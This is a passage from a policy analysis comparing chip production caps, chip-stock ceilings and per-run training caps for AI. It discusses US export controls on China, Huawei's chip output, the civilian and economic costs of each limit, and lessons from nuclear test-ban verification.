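| Training | Any developer with enough chips | Per-run training cap |

A production cap depends most directly on a concentrated chip industry. It needs the consent of the few governments that host the industry's major companies, mainly the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and any of them could make it fail by refusing. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes first monitoring memory production, die fabrication, later manufacturing steps and key equipment such as EUV machines. The same factories make phone chips, but inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

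The first of those signs is already less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and that half of them will use ordinary memory instead of HBM. Those chips have half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's previous model, so they are poor at generating text, but they can still do a lot of arithmetic. A cap enforced only through the HBM makers would miss these chips.

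Enforcing a limit on how many chips a buyer holds requires tracing sales. A dominant seller helps, because its records show where most chips first went. After the first sale, the market is no longer concentrated, since thousands of buyers can resell, rent out or lose their chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told the US Senate in December 2026 that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He was defending his company's record, but the smuggling estimates support his claim. A limit on facilities depends less on sellers, because inspectors can find large sites from their power use and cooling equipment.

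A per-run training cap doesn't directly limit how many chips manufacturers can make. But inspectors have to find the chips to enforce it, and factory records are the best place to start. An unmonitored factory making 12,000 H100-equivalents a year would produce about 1,000 a month, and 1,000 are enough for a secret run of 10^24 FLOP within a month. The cap therefore depends indirectly on a concentrated chip industry, because it can work only if very little production goes unmonitored.

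### US export controls as a test

The closest thing to a real hardware limit is the export controls the United States has imposed on China since October 2022. They apply at several stages of the supply chain. China has never received an EUV machine, because the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019 under American pressure. Later rules covered AI chips, many DUV machines and, from December 2024, HBM.

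China's own output has stayed small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million. For 2026 it expects 1.5 million from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip also does only about half the 8-bit arithmetic of an H100. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected 2026 output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

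Even that figure overstates the capacity of the Chinese supply chain. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM, and some 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 rule took effect, enough for one to two million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If governments negotiated a treaty in public for a year or two, every country would have the same opportunity to stockpile.

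The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* reports that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training, partly because its software is much more mature. Yet DeepSeek and others have released highly competitive models. The controls seem to have made large-scale training harder and slower without keeping Chinese companies far behind the frontier.

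### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

US export policy on AI chips has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China with a 25% tariff. In March 2026 the Commerce Department announced a new tiered licensing system and withdrew it just over a week later, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

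Until recently, Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips outside China. A chip in Malaysia, for example, can train a model for a customer in Beijing. In November 2026 the US government moved to close this gap. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the aim was to align the rules for remote access with those for physical shipments. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users.

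The details resemble a facility limit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for covered chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies based in China or other listed countries. An H100 scores about 16,000 points, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At the speed and utilisation assumed throughout, 750 H100s would take under six weeks to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP but more than ten years to complete one of 10^26.

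The rule counts sites that share resources and balance work between them as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster into several linked buildings. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers. Finally, it makes it harder for fabs and packaging plants to treat an unapproved designer's advanced chip as uncontrolled. This last measure relies heavily on concentration, because checking designers works best when only a few plants can make their chips.

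The first reported effects are delays. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) describes reports that Z.ai may delay GLM-5.5, which the company had expected to release in November, until 2027, and that Moonshot may wait a year or more between major models instead of about six months. These are early reports, and American companies tightened their restrictions on training with their models' outputs at about the same time, so the new rule may not be the only cause.

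### What the controls leave open

China never agreed to the export controls, and nobody has seen it enforce a chip limit against its own companies. So we can't tell from the controls how much less evasion there would be under a limit that China's government agreed to and helped enforce.

They also can't show whether a government would restrain itself. The United States has been limiting a rival while its own companies bought as many chips as they could. An agreed production cap or ceiling would require it to turn down chips that its industry wanted and could afford. Limiting a rival is easier, and Washington has still reversed its policy on that repeatedly, which is a discouraging sign.

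Even the controls' effect on China is uncertain. Without them, Chinese companies would probably have bought far more Nvidia chips, but they might also have invested less in Huawei's. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with a China that never faced restrictions, which estimates of Huawei's output don't provide.

### China's progress in memory, fabrication and lithography

Memory is the tightest constraint for now. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses forecasts of 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's. The 2025 figure may be too high, since *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. Huawei ships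 chips with its own brand of HBM but has not named the manufacturer.

Fabrication has advanced further, though mostly for small chips. SMIC, China's leading fab company, now makes phone processors on a process called N+3 using DUV machines. N+3 fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. TechInsights took one of these processors apart and concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that the process would yield too few working dies for large AI chips. Huawei appears to have partly solved this by using smaller dies, which are less likely to contain a defect. Its latest AI chip has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the previous one had two of about 665.

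Supply, not demand, limits Huawei. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company has brought its next training chip forward by nine months while admitting that supply can't keep up. Goldman Sachs expects China's output of advanced chips of all kinds to fall 34% short of demand in 2035, compared with 92% in 2025, according to Observatorio Global's *China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. In that forecast, SMIC adds capacity for 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month each year until 2031.

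Such an expansion requires lithography machines, and the evidence about them changed quickly in 2026. In June the AI Futures Project based a forecast for China on ASML's history. ASML took 8 to 11 years to get from machines like China's best 2025 prototype to commercial 7-nanometre production. At that pace, China would get there in 2033–2036. A second method, comparing the development of the two industries, gave 2032–2038. For EUV, the two methods together gave 2037–2044.

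A month later, news emerged that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) overstates how much this counts against the forecast, which was for machines in large-scale commercial use at 7 nanometres. The new machines print 28-nanometre features in a single pass, and some of their critical parts come from Japan. The company plans about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML expects to ship 130 in 2026 alone. The 25 Chinese machines would equal about a seventh of the roughly 180 DUV machines China imported from 2021 to 2024.

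Still, the news makes the early end of the forecast more likely. The machines are going to three major Chinese chip makers, including SMIC and CXMT, and the AI Futures Project had named adoption by working fabs as the most important sign to watch. China's other toolmakers are already much stronger. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that those making etching and deposition equipment now outsell the American company KLA.

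EUV remains much further off. In October the startup Langdao Silex showed a light source that it says is made with 90% Chinese components. It produces 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away, but a light source is only one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components. Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. They suspect that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

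### Is the chokepoint permanent?

Chatham House argued in April 2026 that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated. Rising demand makes smuggling lucrative and hard to stop. Developers can improve models with better algorithms, as DeepSeek did. And countries gain from spreading AI through their economies, often with smaller models that need less advanced chips. Chatham House expects any single point of control to fail, so it proposes compute thresholds for training in addition to controls on access to models.

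The argument about algorithms is strong, but it counts against training caps as well as chip limits. The smuggling argument is weaker for the years to 2028. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers gave it that year, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's. Spreading AI through the economy matters for commercial competition, but it has little bearing on a limit meant to hold back frontier training.

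Chatham House also cites Huawei's 2023 phone, the Mate 60 Pro, as proof that controls fail to stop Chinese technology. But the later teardown of an SMIC processor and DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's hardware both suggest that success with phone chips doesn't transfer easily to AI chips. DeepSeek's engineers were good enough to save a great deal of compute, yet they still needed Nvidia chips to train.

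The better reply is that the chokepoint eventually weakens in every forecast, but governments that want to delay a dangerous capability for five or ten years don't need it to be permanent.

People also disagree about whether the controls themselves shorten that period. Huang says restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, while Amodei opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts already expect Chinese chips to reach that share, which supports Huang's point. But since Huawei can't meet existing demand, selling more Nvidia chips to China now would mostly add to China's computing power and do little to slow Huawei.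 Huang's argument is stronger in the long run, because a guaranteed market makes it safer to invest in new fabs.

### How long each limit would survive

The next table compares Huawei's estimated output with the number of chips that matters for each limit. About 8,000 H100-equivalents can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, and the world added about 13 million in 2025. The 2030 row uses Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic scenario, in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026.

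| Year and memory supply | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Time to make 8,000 | Share of the world's 2025 additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | 24 days | 1% |
| 2026, all memory | 880,000 | 3 days | 7% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 3 days | 8% |
| 2030, optimistic | 12–18 million | 4–6 hours | 90–140% |

If the United States and its allies froze their chip production at the 2025 level without China, the freeze would still cover more than 90% of new computing power in 2028. By 2030, in the optimistic scenario, Huawei alone would add about as much computing power as all the producers under the freeze. A production cap without China might therefore last only until around 2030, or into the mid-2030s if shortages of lithography machines slow China.

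A complete halt elsewhere would be riskier for the countries that accepted it. If the shares given earlier apply to the mid-2026 stock of 31 million H100-equivalents, the United States has about 19 million more than China. China would need about 19 years to close that gap at a million a year, but less than two years at the 2030 rate.

A ceiling that outsiders imposed on China's chip stock would fail on a similar schedule. At the 2028 production rate, Chinese factories would double the country's roughly two million H100-equivalents in two years, and at the 2030 rate in one or two months. The November 2026 rule would have the same weakness, because it covers only American technology and couldn't stop a Chinese data centre from installing Huawei's chips.

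A per-run training cap has no such grace period. On paper, even the 120,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 could match the Grok 4 run in about four months. DeepSeek's experience suggests it would take longer in practice, because of software problems that Chinese developers are working to fix. Inspectors can't enforce a cap in a country that makes its own chips and won't let them in, however concentrated the chip industry is in Taiwan or the Netherlands.

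The allies could gain time by disrupting China's existing chip factories. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would stop ASML from servicing the machines already installed there, as well as from selling new ones. Ending service might do more damage than a ban on sales, since the factories rely on those machines today. It would also make China more eager to replace the machines and less willing to sign any agreement.

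### If China were a party

Concentration lets governments deny chips to a country, and it also makes chips easier to count. A second supply chain in China would end the power to deny it chips, but they could still be easy to count because China's chip industry is concentrated too. SMIC makes most of its advanced logic chips, and CXMT is expected to make about ten times as much HBM as the next-largest Chinese supplier. If China let inspectors into a few more plants, they could count its output much as they would count TSMC's. All four limits could then keep working after the West lost control of the chip supply, because they would depend on access to factories rather than on China's inability to build its own.

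A country with its own chip supply chain can leave an agreement and keep making chips, while a country that relies on imports soon runs short. If Anyone Builds It warns that a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. For sales between members, its draft treaty would normally approve chips, which last only a few years in use, but has no such presumption for chipmaking equipment, which can produce chips for much longer. Non-members could buy neither, which would give them a reason to join.

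China might accept inspections in exchange for chips while it still needs foreign ones. But accepting would mean remaining dependent on countries that have spent four years restricting its supply, and the offer becomes less attractive as Chinese toolmakers deliver more machines. Governments that want to make this trade probably have more bargaining power now than they will in the 2030s.

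## Which civilian uses each limit burdens

Governments would also have to weigh how a limit burdens people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. A ceiling on chips would mainly reduce the AI services these people can use, while a training cap would mainly keep developers from building better models for them. Both limits require inspections, but a training cap exposes more people to them.

| Cost | Ceiling on chips | Per-run training cap |
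|---|---|---|
| Services not provided | Anyone who can't pay the higher price of computing | Hardly anyone at first |
| Capabilities not developed | Slower progress, because experiments need chips | Every model above the cap, useful or dangerous |
| Burden of inspection | Chip makers, sellers and data-centre owners | The same companies, plus anyone who trains models on monitored chips |

### Who loses out when chips are scarce

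A freeze on the number of chips would leave today's services running. Epoch AI calculates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's computing power, could generate between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for every person on Earth, depending on the length of the requests. With short or medium-length requests, these chips alone could have handled the entire workload of AI providers worldwide. Agents working on long tasks come closest to exhausting the supply, so a freeze would hold back agents before chatbots.

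The effect on prices depends on how quickly demand outgrows supply. A simple model is

price multiple = (growth in demand ÷ growth in supply)^(1/ε)

where growth in demand means growth at unchanged prices, and ε is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. On Epoch AI's estimates, demand for tokens grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. If ε is 1, the price nearly triples in a year at those rates and rises tenfold if capacity stops growing. If ε is 2, the multiples are 1.7 and 3.2. More efficient models would soften the increase. Epoch AI calls its demand figures highly uncertain, so the gap between the two cases is more informative than either price.

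According to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a July 2026 essay, short-term chip rental prices had risen more than 40% since February, and Google was reportedly paying SpaceX about twice the short-term rate for 110,000 chips. But in late November, The Information described a sudden oversupply in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A ceiling that took effect during a glut would burden users little until demand caught up.

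According to the essay, scarcity would probably price out the uses that earn least per chip, such as short AI-generated videos, and new developers without revenue. By its estimate, an H100 that could do a software engineer's job should rent for over $250,000 a year, or 15 times the July price. Expensive chips would also favour the leading AI companies, because a weaker model that needs more computation for the same result would waste more money. A limit on chips could therefore concentrate the market even if it applied equally to every buyer.

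Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models in a shortage. Those models improve so fast that users might not lose any capability they have now. Businesses would probably keep agents where they replace expensive labour and drop them where the savings are small.

**Science and medicine.** Academic researchers are badly placed to outbid companies for chips. IFP puts a typical grant from the US National Institutes of Health at about $600,000 over three to five years. At the rental price implied by the July essay, roughly $16,700 per H100 a year, the grant would rent 36 chips for one year. At 15 times that price, it would rent two or three. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies now dominate ownership of large AI clusters, so many scientists would have to rent from the firms they were bidding against. A government could give scientists more money, but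 under a ceiling on chips, the extra money would only move chips from other users.

**Weather forecasting.** AI weather models are small. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a leading model from 2023, on 32 of its own chips in about four weeks. The model produces a ten-day forecast on one chip in under a minute. Such forecasts should remain affordable even if chip prices rise steeply. Higher prices would hinder the development of new models more, because it takes many trial runs.

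**Self-driving cars.** Carmakers need chips in data centres for training and in every vehicle for driving. If a treaty counted the vehicles' chips and each had a quarter of an H100's speed, a million cars would use 250,000 H100-equivalents of a country's quota. CNAS (2026) describes how carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic. By the time they wanted the chips again, manufacturers had given the capacity to others, and cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked parts costing a few dollars.

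**Graphics.** A narrow definition of AI chips would not affect game and film studios, but a wide one could. If a gaming card counted as a tenth of an H100, a studio with more than 160 cards for rendering would exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored sites, though a household with one card would not.

### What exemptions would do

A treaty could try to protect hospitals or universities by exempting their chips from the ceiling. The same chips can train a frontier model, so inspectors would have to check what the exempt owners were computing, and avoiding such checks is the main advantage of a hardware limit. If exempt users held 5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, a million would be exempt, and a thousand of those could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in a month.

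Reserving part of the quota for these users would be safer. The total would then stay the same, and a university that secretly rented out its chips would break the allocation rules without raising the country's computing power. Universities would still be strongly tempted to do this if the market price were several times what they paid. Catching them would require some inspection of how the chips are used, but mistakes would matter less.

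If Anyone Builds It avoids much of this problem by letting chip production continue under monitoring. Its notes treat a ban on new chips as a fallback if monitoring proves infeasible, because a ban would sacrifice the value of chips for uses other than AI research and development. Even under a ban, inspectors would have to visit the factories to confirm that they had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

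### What a training cap would prevent

A training cap does not restrict existing services and may make them cheaper, since chips that developers would have used for giant runs could serve customers instead. Its main drawback is that the public loses the use of models that developers would otherwise have trained.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 165 released models above 10^25 FLOP (90% confidence interval of 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148) by the end of 2028 if trends continued. In a later projection, Epoch AI expects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 by 2030, and says the true total may be higher because developers don't document every model publicly. One company may release several of these models, so the counts don't show how many developers a cap would stop.

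Training costs give a better idea of who those developers are. At the July rental price and the usual speed and utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $130 million, which only large companies and governments can afford. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.3 million, which start-ups and well-funded laboratories can afford. The typical health grant would pay for about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP if the researchers spent all of it on one run, so even the low cap would rarely stop them.

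Some biology models exceed the low cap. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, reported using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, which designs proteins. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, which models DNA, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula given earlier. GraphCast, which forecasts weather, used only about 10^22 FLOP. Self-driving car companies rarely publish their training totals, so it is hard to say how close they are to the cap.

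Exempting narrow models from the cap would spare weather forecasting and driving at little risk. Biology is harder because it includes some of the specialised systems that Sastry and colleagues worry could be dangerous at small scale. A government might reasonably let a weather service exceed the cap but decide case by case whether a model that designs proteins may do so.

The value of the general-purpose models that a cap would prohibit is much harder to judge. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had little effect on overall productivity so far, but they think large and lasting gains are likely. They cite protein science and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, in the mathematics of fluids, as examples of AI tools already speeding up research. Any estimate of the loss would depend on a forecast of what the prohibited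 models could have done. Better algorithms would also recover part of the loss within a few years, which would benefit users but defeat the purpose of the cap.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up beneficial capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They consider this worthwhile because they think continuing the race risks human extinction. Someone who puts that risk at one in a million will not be persuaded, so the dispute over a cap's burdens is partly about how large the risk is.

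### The investment boom

By late 2026, American spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the construction and equipment alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports about three-quarters of the additional investment. With the rise in share prices included, he estimated that the boom had raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

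An earlier estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by Epoch AI, suggested that AI-related investment played a larger role, contributing about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. Furman's treatment of imports probably explains much of the difference, though the two studies also cover different periods and measure different things.

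In Furman's simulation, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower in the year after. He says this would be nothing like a recession. This is close to an estimate of how a chip freeze would affect total spending, but it leaves out any productivity that AI adds, and so most of the services people would lose. It is also only one model, and it treats a collapse as a faster reversal of the boom.

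The financial system might not behave so symmetrically. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that stress in one area has become more likely to spread. The Bank expects hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers' potential exposure is just over $4 trillion when the Bank adds leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit to the debt already issued.

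The three main policies would strand different assets.

| Policy | What loses value | What keeps or gains value |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on new chips | Chip factories' AI business, data centres still waiting for chips, orders for future equipment | Chips already in use |
| Cut in existing chips | The chips that owners give up, and the buildings and power supplies designed for them | The chips that remain |
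| Training cap | Networks built for the largest runs, shares priced on ever-better models | Chips that can switch to inference |

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at $41 billion, about two-thirds for computing equipment and one-third for the site and power. A freeze that left a finished campus without chips would strand about $14 billion of buildings and power equipment. Removing all the chips from a working campus would add about $27 billion of hardware to that loss. Cloud companies and their lenders would bear most of the loss directly, since cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*).

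Van Nieuwerburgh also warns investors that new technology could make today's chips obsolete. A freeze would remove much of that risk, because nobody could install anything better. Loans secured on existing chips might therefore become safer, but loans for unfinished sites would become much riskier.

A training cap appears to have the lowest economic cost of the three limits because it would leave almost all of the hardware in use, but it could still hurt share prices. About half of the boost to GDP in Furman's simulation comes from share prices, which depend partly on investors expecting better models. If a cap convinced them that progress would stop, it could reverse much of that gain even if every data centre kept running.

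A production freeze would also help some people, because fewer orders for AI chips could make phones and mortgages somewhat cheaper. AI companies compete with phone and computer makers for the same factories, and their share of TSMC's 3-nanometre production will rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, according to the July essay's forecast. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips, and that AI's effects on prices are large enough to raise headline inflation. Interest rates have risen too, which Furman says discourages housebuilding.

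### Ordinary regulation or a surveillance state

Several critics of Plan A called its chip rules "Orwellian". In his July 2026 reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the chip rules to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies must register with the government and accept inspections, and doctors and patients have to do extra paperwork. Few people think these drug rules have created a police state. There are fewer AI chip factories than Xanax factories, and they belong to larger companies, so he thinks they would be even easier to regulate.

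Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls about 30% a year. At that rate, a 5% increase would delay the fall in prices by about seven weeks. He also guesses that chip making, now about as regulated as the average American industry, would become more tightly regulated than 95% of the others. A chip expert he consulted agreed that it would end up at the 95th percentile but thought it was starting from the 20th.

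The price guess seems reasonable for registration and inspections, and it fits the earlier estimates for network taps, which were at most 1.5% of a data centre's price. But it does not cover a ceiling that makes chips scarce. The US government sets a comparable ceiling for Adderall by limiting how much of its active ingredient manufacturers may make each year. Alexander himself mentions "occasional crippling shortages" among the drawbacks of drug regulation.

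His reply to the surveillance charge is also stronger for hardware limits than for training caps. Counting chips requires records much like those that drug regulators keep, while some methods of enforcing a training cap could expose customers' messages. Plan A includes checks on both chips and their use, as well as software that would eventually let the United States and China halt each other's chips, a power no foreign government has over pharmacies. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but complains that the plan lacks decision procedures. That lack also makes surveillance more worrying, because people have more to fear from a government's access to their records when nobody has settled how it may use them.

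Alexander replies that much of this surveillance already exists. The January 2026 rules for chip sales to China require identity checks on customers, and chipmakers must certify the physical security of the data centres involved and have an outside laboratory test the chips. OpenAI monitors conversations, and about a dozen of its employees debated whether to report a user who later killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would stop companies from keeping consumers' chats. The comparison shows that some critics are inconsistent, but existing surveillance is a weak reason to accept more.

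The burden on researchers depends heavily on the thresholds. Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP, an amount of computation one H100 can perform in under ten months for about $13,000 at the July price. Thousands of small academic and commercial projects could come under that rule. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their treaty creates some paths to authoritarian abuse.

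### Open-weight models

Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models from 2030, though nobody would search private computers for old ones. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom but doubts it would be a large one, because the latest open models already cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may not give away models that cost $10 billion. Governments may also act before then, since a developer can't add safeguards against hacking to a model that anyone can download and alter.

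In exchange, companies would have to publish their research so that others could build comparable models. The plan's forecasters expect about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. Alexander is less confident. He worries that a government could adopt the ban, which concentrates power, without the research-sharing requirement that counteracts this. Neither a chip ceiling nor a training cap requires a complete ban, since small open models can stay below either limit.

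### Phones, laptops and home AI

Under Plan A, no one would need a licence for a phone or laptop. Its rules would reach consumer chips only if production were heading for about twice today's level, at which point someone might gather enough devices for a frontier training run unnoticed. Governments could then cap the number of chips that can train AI and let manufacturers trade permits, which buyers would experience as a tax. They could also require a redesign that prevents training, and allow unlimited production of the redesigned chips. Alexander thinks a redesign is more likely and expects any tax to be brief, but he does not estimate the cost of either.

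The redesign may be harder than he suggests. Phones and laptops increasingly run AI models themselves, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that anyone could make a chip useful for inference but useless for training. If they are right, governments would have to choose between a lasting tax and devices that are worse at running AI.

The rules would sooner affect people who want powerful hardware at home. One reader of Astral Codex Ten wrote that they would buy AI chips for home use if the chips were affordable. Nvidia already sells desktop AI machines that a treaty might well classify as controlled. People could keep running existing open models on small machines, but larger machines might have to move to a monitored data centre, where their owners would lose the privacy that made a home computer attractive.

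## What nuclear and naval treaties show

Governments have accepted burdensome limits and foreign inspectors before, though mostly for weapons. Some treaties limit an activity, as a training cap would, and nuclear test bans are the main example. Others limit stocks of missiles or warships, as a chip limit would limit stocks of chips. The 1922 naval treaty and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did both.

### Test bans

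The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Negotiators had first aimed for a complete ban but gave up, partly because they couldn't agree on how to detect underground tests. Testing then moved underground, where it was still legal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes how the Soviet and British programmes made this move, while France and China, which had not signed, kept testing above ground. About 700 of the more than 1,000 American tests took place after the treaty. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

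The closest nuclear precedent for a training cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which left underground testing legal but limited each American or Soviet test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), diplomats wrote the treaty in about three weeks and printed it with the threshold left blank, and Nixon and Brezhnev quickly settled the number in Moscow. However, the two countries did not agree on how to measure a test's yield until 1990.

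Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from the size of its seismic waves:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The value of b is around 0.75, while a depends on the local rock. Waves weaken less in the hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so the same explosion registered about 0.35 magnitude units higher there. An analyst who used Nevada's value of a would overestimate a Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three, and mistake a legal 150-kiloton test for one of more than 400 kilotons. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) concluded that failure to account properly for such differences had led to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating.

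Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* says these claims held up the treaty in the US Senate while American intelligence lacked sound data on Soviet geology. It adds that the Soviet Union was cheating on other agreements, so suspicion was not unreasonable. But van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the measurement errors because they wanted testing to continue.

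The two countries resolved the dispute by measuring explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), the final rules allowed inspections of tests planned above 35 kilotons. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, the other country could also measure the yield on site, from the speed of the shock wave in the surrounding rock.

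A training cap could have a similar calibration problem. Suppose an inspector estimates a run's size from the number of chips and the days they ran, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. If the developer used 8-bit arithmetic at 50%, the run was 2.5 times as large as the estimate. Governments could avoid years of accusations by jointly measuring some agreed training runs before the cap took effect.

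The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatories but cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The treaty's organisation runs a monitoring network anyway, with 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 (CTBTO, 2026). These monitor vibrations in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive material.

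*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026) reports that countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the 50 years before the treaty and have announced fewer than a dozen in the 30 years since. Floyd, who heads the organisation, credits verification. Other causes probably contributed, because the Soviet Union and the United States had already stopped testing by 1992 and both had a great deal of data from earlier tests. Still, the ban has largely held, even though it has not become binding law.

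The monitoring network is weakest at identifying very small explosions. It can identify tests with yields of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a much smaller test in June 2020. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Piotrowski, 2026) describes the alleged method of setting off the device in an underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves. The network recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart, but its data could not establish their cause. On-site inspections might settle the question, but the treaty allows them only once it enters into force. China denies the accusation, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

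The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests is 300 times the monitoring network's detection threshold. A complete ban is harder to verify because it also covers explosions far below that threshold. Similarly, a training cap of 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to verify than one of 10^24.

### Ceilings on missiles and warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them. A missile silo is a large fixed structure and a missile submarine takes years to build, while a warhead is small enough to hide almost anywhere. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the two countries relied on their own intelligence to verify the SALT agreements.

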